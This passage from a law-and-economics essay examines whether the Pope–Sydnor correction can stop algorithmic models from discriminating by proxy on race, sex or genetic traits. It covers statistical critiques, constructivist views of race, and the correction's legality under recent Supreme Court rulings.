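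In the example, if a lasso drops *S* because *X* carries much of the same information, the weight on *X* returns to 50. Entering the average of *S* then changes nothing, and the supposedly corrected prices are still 110 and 160. The analyst could exempt *S* from the penalty, but the penalty would still shrink the weight on *X*, so *S* would absorb some of *X*'s own effect and the correction would remove too much.

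Prince and Schwarcz had warned that the method could become "immensely complicated" for the models that AI produces, but they presented this as a practical difficulty. Gillis's result is more damaging, because the correction relies on a model's individual weights, which can be close to arbitrary even when the model predicts well. Gillis therefore doubts more generally that controlling a model's inputs can prevent discrimination. But the experiment covers only one technique and two datasets, so it does not rule out the correction for simpler models with few variables, such as many insurance tariffs.

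A well-estimated model can still lack important data. In the earlier redlining example, where default depended only on income, which the bank had not recorded, correcting for race would cut the racial gap in predictions from 2.5 points to 1.8, whereas adding income would widen it to 3.8. The correction removes an income effect as if it were a race effect, although the bank could lawfully have used income. So when proxying is indirect, Prince and Schwarcz's two remedies, correcting the model and giving it more data, can move the gap in opposite directions.

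Kristen Altenburger and Daniel Ho's *When Algorithms Import Private Bias Into Public Enforcement* applied the correction to restaurant food safety and cautioned against using it everywhere, particularly where the disparity comes from bias. Suppose customers unfairly report restaurants serving a certain cuisine, and a model learns from their complaints. Adding the owners' ethnicity to the model will remove bias that falls equally on all owners of that ethnicity, but not bias against the cuisine itself, because cuisine predicts complaints even among owners of the same ethnicity.

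Prince and Schwarcz replied in a footnote that they were addressing a different problem, that of traits statistically linked to the outcome. The reply works best for insurance, where the target is the money the insurer pays out. It is weaker for hiring, because biased performance ratings can make sex or race predict the recorded outcome even if neither predicts how well people work. A model trained on those ratings could discriminate by proxy in Prince and Schwarcz's sense, and the correction would remove only part of the harm.

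### Can an analyst subtract race?

Fanna Gamal raises a more basic objection in *The Algorithmic Racial Proxy* (April 2026), which is that race may have no separate effect to remove. Data on race come from asking people or from an institution's records, and both depend on shared beliefs about who belongs to which race. Historically, Americans applied those beliefs by looking at the same features now called proxies. Nineteenth-century courts decided people's race from their hair texture or the shape of their nose. Census enumerators classified people of mixed white and Native American descent partly by whether they lived among white people or Native Americans.

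Gamal concludes that such features help to *constitute* race, and that it is therefore paradoxical to treat race and its proxies as separate variables. Gamal objects to describing what is left after the correction, such as the district's 3.0 points in the redlining example, as free of race, but does not dispute the arithmetic.

The philosopher Lily Hu reaches a similar conclusion from a theory of what race is. As Hellman explains Hu's "thick constructivist" view, some of the correlations machine learning finds reveal part of what it is, socially, to be Black, rather than just what tends to happen to Black people. Whether an algorithm discriminates by race or by something merely correlated with race therefore depends on which account of race is right.

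This is a serious problem for anyone who calls a corrected model race-neutral, but it does not apply equally to every trait or variable. A laboratory test establishes whether someone carries a BRCA variant, and joining a Facebook group is not part of carrying one. Ancestry is plausibly part of race, but a customer's current postcode is less obviously so, even if officials once used residence to decide doubtful cases. Gamal's historical examples show that what counts as part of race has changed, but a further argument is needed to show which present-day variables count.

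Hellman thinks that a proxy should receive the same scrutiny as the trait itself, and that this makes it less important to distinguish proxies for a trait from aspects of it. On her account, if an employer refuses to hire wheelchair users, a court need not decide whether using a wheelchair is a proxy for disability or an aspect of it, because the employer faces the same burden of justification either way. She accepts that some features might help constitute a trait without being proxies for it, so the distinction could still matter in some cases.

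Her answer is more useful to a judge than to an analyst, because someone must still decide which variables to set to their average before applying the correction. If *X* deserves the same treatment as *S*, the analyst should set both to their averages, and everyone in the example will pay 135. This would remove the remaining gap of 12, but prices would no longer reflect anything the insurer had learned from *X*.

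### Is the correction lawful?

The correction also requires firms to collect data that many avoid holding for legal reasons. Prince and Schwarcz worried that a firm might discover how well a protected trait predicts its costs and start discriminating deliberately. Measuring the trait openly could also cause an insult that hidden proxies avoid. In principle, the firm needs the trait only for the people whose records train the model, because the model uses the trait's average value for every new customer. Even that is difficult with genetic information, because many people have never had a test and GINA generally stops employers and health insurers from asking for the results.

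Prince and Schwarcz were also unsure whether the law allows the method, since it uses a protected trait to stop that trait from affecting how people are treated. They expected that if a government required the method, someone would argue that the state was forcing private firms to discriminate.

Hellman gave a partial answer in *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness* (2020), which challenged the assumption that the law forbids every use of race within an algorithm. She argued that using race to work out how informative other traits are, for example, can be lawful because it need not amount to treating people differently on the basis of race. The Pope–Sydnor correction looks easier to defend legally than a model that applies different rules to different groups, because race affects the weights during training but two applicants who differ only in race get the same prediction.

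The Supreme Court's 2023 decision in *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* made such arguments riskier. The Court applied strict scrutiny, its most demanding test, and ended race-conscious admissions at public and private universities. It did not consider algorithms, and it still let universities consider how race had affected an applicant's life. But it repeated an old principle that, as Fagan quotes it, what "cannot be done directly cannot be done indirectly".

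Somin and Wilcox (2025), in *Proxy Discrimination in Public Contracting*, read existing precedent as forbidding governments from replacing racial preferences with deliberately chosen proxies. But their argument is about preferences, whereas the correction removes racial information from a neutral variable. It sets no target for any group, and in the example it raises the price for some people with the protected trait. A supporter could reasonably say it makes a formally colour-blind model colour-blind in practice.

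Scholars already disagreed on this question before the ruling. Ho and Alice Xiang argued in 2020 that most methods of making algorithms fairer would probably count as affirmative action under modern law. Pauline Kim replied in 2022 that removing bias from a model in a race-aware way does not classify anyone by race and should not trigger strict scrutiny.

Banks, Charles and colleagues (2026), in *Antidiscrimination Law in an AI-Pervaded World*, think recent decisions favour the stricter view, although they oppose it. The main precedent they cite is *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), in which New Haven discarded the results of a fire service promotion exam because white candidates had done better than Black candidates. The Supreme Court held that this was disparate treatment. By the same reasoning, an employer that finds a racial gap in a screening model's results and retrains the model to narrow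 it could be discriminating. In April 2026 the Court went further in *Louisiana v. Callais*, a case about voting districts, by sharply limiting when the Voting Rights Act calls for race-conscious remedies. Banks and colleagues read the decision to imply that only countering intentional discrimination would justify taking race into account.

In June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel applied similar reasoning to employment. It concluded that federal guidelines on disparate impact in hiring are unconstitutional, partly because they push employers towards race-based decisions. Courts do not have to follow that opinion. Banks and colleagues also mention a narrower reading of *Ricci*, in which the city's mistake was to throw out the exam results after candidates had spent months preparing. A firm that builds the correction into a model before using it does not upset anyone's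 expectations in that way. Its legal position is weaker if it adopts the correction after seeing the racial gap, in order to reduce it.

These constitutional objections are strongest for race. Courts apply a less demanding test to classifications by sex and would probably apply the most lenient test to genetic information. A state could therefore require insurers to correct for BRCA status with less constitutional risk than for race, if it could find a lawful source of genetic data.
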